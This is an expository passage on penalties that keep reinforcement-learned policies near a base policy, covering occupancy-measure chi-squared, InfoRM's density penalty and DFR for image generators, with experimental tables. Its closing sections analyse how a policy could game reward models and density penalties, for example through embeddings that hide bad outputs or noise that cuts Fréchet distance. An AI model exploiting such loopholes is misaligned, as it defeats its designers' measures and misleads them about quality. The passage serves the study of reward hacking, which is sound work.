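Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the KL penalty. They compare the states and actions that two policies reach instead of the choices the policies make in each state, and they replace KL with the chi-squared divergence.

A policy's occupancy measure μ is the distribution of states, or of states and actions, that it visits over time. Small changes in behaviour can add up to large changes in occupancy. In the paper's blood-glucose simulator, the measured reward includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the base policy action by action, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a language model that writes a single answer to a prompt, comparing policies by their actions is equivalent to comparing them by their occupancy.

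The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = E_μ[ μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1 ]

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the base policy, and s and a are a state and an action. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a language model writes the 60-nat loop 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 0.55 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10^22. A chi-squared penalty therefore rules out even occasional use of very improbable outputs, unless its coefficient is minute.

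The choice of chi-squared comes from a theorem. Let c be the correlation between the measured and true rewards under the base policy, and express all gains in standard deviations of the respective reward. The measured reward is then c times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the error's contribution by at most √((1 − c²) χ²). Subtracting this from the measured gain leaves

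true gain ≥ (1/c) × ( measured gain − √((1 − c²) χ²) )

With a correlation of c = 0.8, a measured gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 1. If χ² rises to 16, the lower limit falls to −0.5, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. A higher correlation requires a smaller penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments: simulators of traffic, pandemic control and blood glucose, a language model trained on a small reward model and judged by a larger one, and a grid on which a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the measured reward also rises when the robot stands in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes then appear to be watered. The table shows median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

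| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
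| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the worst outcomes. Penalties that compared both states and actions worked clearly better than penalties on actions alone, especially for glucose, where the action-only penalties did not improve on the base policy.

The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Its advantage for the language model, 16.94 against 16.81, is smaller than the variation between runs with KL. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared states without actions, KL was better on the pandemic task, at −10.24 against −10.68, and chi-squared barely improved on the base policy in the traffic task, at −2.18. Chi-squared did work over a wider range of penalty strengths, which is useful in practice because a designer who can't measure the true reward can't pick the best strength for each method, as the table does.

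Nobody can calculate these occupancy ratios exactly, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states from the base policy's and uses that network's output as an estimate of log(μ/μ₀). The penalty is a density reward based on a ratio of two densities. Unlike a single density, this ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Density as a penalty

A KL penalty on text depends on how probable the words are, while a density penalty depends on where the output's embedding lies. Under a density penalty, the policy can therefore reword an answer freely as long as its embedding stays in a familiar region.

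Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this idea inside a reward model called InfoRM. They train it to discard information about a response that doesn't help predict people's preferences, which gives a compact internal embedding. They then estimate the mean and covariance of this embedding over responses from the policy before reinforcement learning, and change the reward to

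R(y) − γ D(y)

where D is the Mahalanobis distance from that mean and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

They chose this penalty because responses that GPT-4 had flagged as overcautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive lay much farther from the mean than normal ones. This separation depended on both the distance measure and the embedding. Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate the flagged responses from the rest, and in an ordinary reward model's embedding, outliers did not reliably correspond to flagged responses.

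Miao and colleagues compared the density penalty with a KL penalty and with no penalty. Every comparison used InfoRM as the reward model and GPT-4 as the judge. The ranges cover four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent of the density penalty | Prompts | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Helpfulness | 26–32% | 19–28% |
| No penalty | Harmlessness | 35–44% | 16–20% |
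| KL penalty | Helpfulness | 51–62% | 13–17% |
| KL penalty | Harmlessness | 30–33% | 24–28% |

Compared with no penalty, the density penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where unpenalized policies still deteriorated late in training. The KL penalty did nearly as well on those prompts. On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone was already stable, the KL penalty seems mainly to have limited the policy's improvement.

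In October 2026, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* applied density penalties to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its method, DFR, penalizes the distance between the distribution of the generator's pictures and that of the pretrained version's. Each picture's share of the penalty is how fast this distance grows as the picture becomes slightly more probable. This share acts as an extra reward, so the best policy has the same form as before, with the extra reward added to R(y).

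One version uses the Fréchet distance. Another uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average distances between pictures. For a picture x, the MMD reward is

(average distance from x to the generator's other pictures) − (average distance from x to the pretrained generator's pictures)

with every distance first raised to a fixed power between 0 and 2. As in energy-based fine-tuning, repulsion and attraction cancel when the distributions match. But matching average embeddings is not enough here, because this form of MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical in the space where it measures distance. DFR measures it in the generator's own compressed image space, without a separate encoder.

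The main task was to draw the right objects in the right places. The table compares generators when they reached a task score of 0.96, up from 0.63 before training. Drift is the Fréchet distance from the pretrained model's pictures, measured on Inception embeddings, and diversity is a perceptual distance between pictures for the same prompt. All versions also include a KL-style penalty.

| Added reward | Drift | Diversity |
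|---|---|---|
| None | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| Perceptual diversity | 114.5 | 0.225 |
| Pretrained generator | – | 0.302 |

Strengthening the KL-style penalty alone did not achieve this, because the generators then failed to reach 0.96 in every run. Training with the KL-style penalty alone reduced diversity by 0.128, and MMD restored 0.022 of that loss. On a second task, drawing legible text, MMD lowered drift to 124.9, from 136.8 with the best KL-only setting, but raised diversity only from 0.192 to 0.197. The added rewards made each training step 3% to 9% slower.

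### Gaming a density penalty

A density penalty depends on an embedding, so a policy could in principle evade it in the same ways it exploits a density reward. InfoRM calculates both the reward and the penalty from one embedding. If a bad response lands among good ones in that embedding, it earns a good response's reward and avoids the penalty, and increasing γ changes nothing. A noise pattern cut an image generator's Fréchet distance by almost a quarter without improving any picture, which is direct evidence that a policy could lower a Fréchet penalty in a similar way. MMD has no such loophole in theory, but DFR estimates it from only eight reference pictures per prompt.

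The Mahalanobis penalty also favours the centre. An ordinary response lies about √d from the mean, so a response exactly at the mean gains about γ√d over it. A designer could remove this incentive by penalizing only distance beyond √d, which has a similar effect to putting a ceiling on a log density.

A policy has much less to gain from gaming a penalty than from gaming a reward. A distance can't fall below zero, so the policy can at most avoid the penalty entirely. A Fréchet or MMD penalty starts at zero because the policy starts out identical to the reference, so evasion becomes worthwhile only after the main reward has pulled the policy away. The policy must then find changes that raise the main reward without raising the penalty, which should be harder than doing either alone.

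The experiments so far show no evasion. DFR's MMD version lowered drift measured in Inception and DINOv2 embeddings, neither of which its reward used. Miao and colleagues' penalized policies produced few outliers, but this is weak evidence because training directly reduced the distances used to identify outliers. GPT-4 judgments favoring these policies' answers are better evidence, though GPT-4 may share some of the reward model's biases. Neither study searched for bad outputs with high rewards and low penalties, the kind of test that exposed flaws in ordinary reward models.

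Combining a density penalty with a KL penalty, as DFR does, should stop more exploits than either alone, because they measure different things. A repetitive loop can incur little KL penalty and still have an unusual embedding, while a string built to have an embedding close to those of good answers is usually very improbable under the reference model. An answer made of stock phrases may avoid both penalties, because the reference model writes such phrases constantly and their embeddings may lie near the middle of those of its outputs. If these answers score well on the main reward, a larger KL weight β slows the policy's drift toward them, but a larger density weight γ could speed it up.
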